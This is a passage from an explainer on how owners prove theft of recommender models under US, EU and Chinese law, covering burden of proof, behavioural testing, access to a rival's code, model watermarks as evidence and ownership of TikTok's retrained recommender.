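In the United States, the owner has to show that misappropriation is more likely than not. It can do so indirectly, with evidence that the rival had access to the secret and then produced something similar. The rival will usually answer with evidence that it developed its version independently, but in California, for example, the owner still has to persuade the court that the rival used improper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive also leaves the burden of proof on the owner. An owner who wants an interim order has to offer whatever evidence is reasonably available that it holds a secret and that the rival took it unlawfully.

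Chinese law shifts more of the burden of proof to the accused company. Under Article 39 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law (Article 32 until 2025), the owner first offers preliminary evidence that it kept the information confidential and that someone has infringed it. As ALB's *October 2023 (China Edition)* (2023) explains, the accused company must then prove that the information isn't a trade secret. If the owner also shows that the company had access to the secret and is using substantially the same information, the company must prove that it didn't infringe.

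The most useful ruling for behavioural evidence came from the Supreme People's Court in August 2025. The plaintiff made a device that recognises a fingertip on a page and reads out the word beside it. Its former chief technology officer founded a competitor and hired key technical staff. Less than two months after its founding, the new company was supplying the same function to a maker of learning tablets. The plaintiff had taken 17 or 19 months to develop it, depending on the account.

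The plaintiff couldn't see the competitor's training code, so the court had both products tested with the same materials and test subjects. According to *Trade Secret Adjudication Trends of the Supreme People's Court IP Tribunal (2025)* (Zhao, 2026), the products performed almost identically, even in their mistakes. The court inferred that the competitor had used the plaintiff's algorithm and training data. It reversed the first ruling, which had found the evidence insufficient, and ordered five defendants to pay 500,000 RMB.

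Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, consider shared mistakes powerful evidence for owners who can't access a rival's code. They probably are, but the court also knew that the founder had run the plaintiff's technology and that the competitor had finished implausibly fast. A rival that had only seen the public product would have been much harder to catch this way.

The court's other published trade-secret rulings from 2025 have the same limitation. Zhao analysed all 11, and none concerned an outsider who had worked from a public service. Nine involved former employees or executives, and two involved business partners who had received the secrets legitimately. The court changed the earlier ruling in all 11 cases, mostly in the owner's favour, but it had published only 11 of the 51 cases it concluded that year, so these results are weak evidence of how owners usually fare.

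Chinese courts have applied a similar idea to software copyright. If an owner can't obtain the accused program's source code but shows that what it displays while running is highly consistent with the owner's program, a court may presume the two are substantially similar. The accused company can rebut this with a reasonable explanation, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases 2025 Annual Report on Legal Application Issues* (2026). Having similar customers would often be a reasonable explanation for similarities between two recommenders.

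A company that developed its recommender independently should be able to produce records of how it did so. Courts check such records carefully. In one case, the laboratory notebooks contained no corrections, recorded success in the first experiment and showed signs of backdating. In another, the assembly instructions were dated a year before the design drawings. Dated training logs and abandoned model versions would be more convincing, partly because real development includes failed attempts.

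### How a court gets to see the rival's model

An American owner can demand the rival's code and models once its complaint is plausible enough to proceed, and behavioural evidence can help make it plausible. The owner must also identify its own trade secret. California law requires this before the owner can demand documents. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that the federal statute does not, although the owner must still be specific eventually. A list of model choices and weights, like Zhisou's, might be specific enough, but "our recommendation algorithm" won't be.

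The rival's recommender is usually a trade secret too, so courts limit who can see it. Under the model order that the federal court in northern California uses, the rival puts its source code on a secured computer with no internet connection in a locked room. The owner's lawyers and approved experts can read and search the code there and ask for limited portions on paper, but they can't copy the files. The owner's engineers normally don't get access. In a recommender case, the order should also let the expert run the model, because nobody can judge a few million parameters by reading them.

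In the EU, courts can restrict access to confidential documents and hearings to a small group, but that group must include at least one person from each party as well as the lawyers, so the accused company has less protection from a competitor's staff. Rules on obtaining evidence vary more. An EU directive lets copyright and patent owners ask a court to order an opponent to produce specified evidence, while trade-secret owners depend largely on national procedure.

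In Beijing, an owner can ask the court in writing to order the other side to produce evidence it controls. The owner can also ask the other side directly first, and 北京市高级人民法院 (2021) advises judges that they may consider an unjustified refusal. Refusing a court order can be expensive. The largest award in Zhao's sample, 381.63 million RMB, went against a machine-tool company that withheld technical materials and admitted destroying all its drawings of the disputed machines.

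The owner still needs a case before it can ask for these orders. Zhichanli's *北京知产法院发布《侵犯商业秘密民事案件诉讼举证参考》* (2021) reports that when the Beijing Intellectual Property Court published a guide to proving trade-secret claims, it attributed owners' difficulties partly to the secrecy of the subject and partly to their poor record-keeping.

### Whether a court would accept a watermark

No court seems to have accepted or rejected a model watermark as evidence of ownership. The closest example is the shared mistakes in the fingertip case, but those were more like a fingerprint because nobody had put them there on purpose. The false entries in *Feist* were a deliberate mark that worked, but a planted phone number is much easier to explain to a judge than a statistical excess of green films. The court dismissed Genius's case without deciding what its apostrophes proved.

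No obvious rule bars such evidence. In an American federal court, an expert would have to show that the method is reliable and that she applied it reliably. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong, and whether other experts accept it. A memorised sequence with a dated deposit should do reasonably well, provided the expert doesn't pretend that its checks are independent. The green-item test in its published form would be easy to attack because it can flag a clean model.

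A watermark also proves only part of the case. In China, it might show that the rival is using substantially the same information, but the owner would still have to prove that the rival had access to the secret. A rival that queried the public service had access to the recommendation lists, which may not count as access to the secret. In an American trade-secret case, a mark that survived in a surrogate would suggest that the rival had trained on the owner's recommendations, but the rival could admit that and still argue that it reverse engineered the model lawfully. The mark would be more useful in a contract case, where training on the recommendations may itself be the breach.

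### Who owns TikTok's American recommender?

Most of these claims depend on the owner knowing what it owns, which can be unclear. For example, the joint venture that runs TikTok's American business is retraining an algorithm licensed from ByteDance, and the Justice Department's opinion on the codebase didn't decide who owns the retrained algorithm.

The licence's terms do not appear to be public, so any answer is conditional. ByteDance presumably still owns the copyright in the code it wrote, since a licence is not a sale and retraining on new data doesn't change who wrote the code. Under American copyright law, the venture would own only what it added, and the licence could require it to transfer even that to ByteDance.

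Ownership of the parameters is harder to determine. The venture's parameters derive from ByteDance's if it continued training from them, but not if it started from random numbers, even with the same code. Since copyright may not cover parameters, the licence matters more than any general rule. Trade-secret law doesn't settle ownership either, because under the American statute a licensee can count as a secret's "owner" and sue over it. ByteDance and the venture could therefore both have rights in the same recommender.

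A behavioural test couldn't settle such a dispute. ByteDance's marks might well turn up in the venture's model, but the venture had permission to use the original. The court would have to decide whether that permission had ended, or whether it covered what the venture did next. Anyone licensing a recommender should therefore agree in advance who owns the retrained parameters and whether the licensee can keep using them after the licence ends. The contract should also cover distillation. Otherwise the licensee could train a surrogate on the recommender's lists shortly before the licence runs out, return every file, and keep most of what it had paid for.
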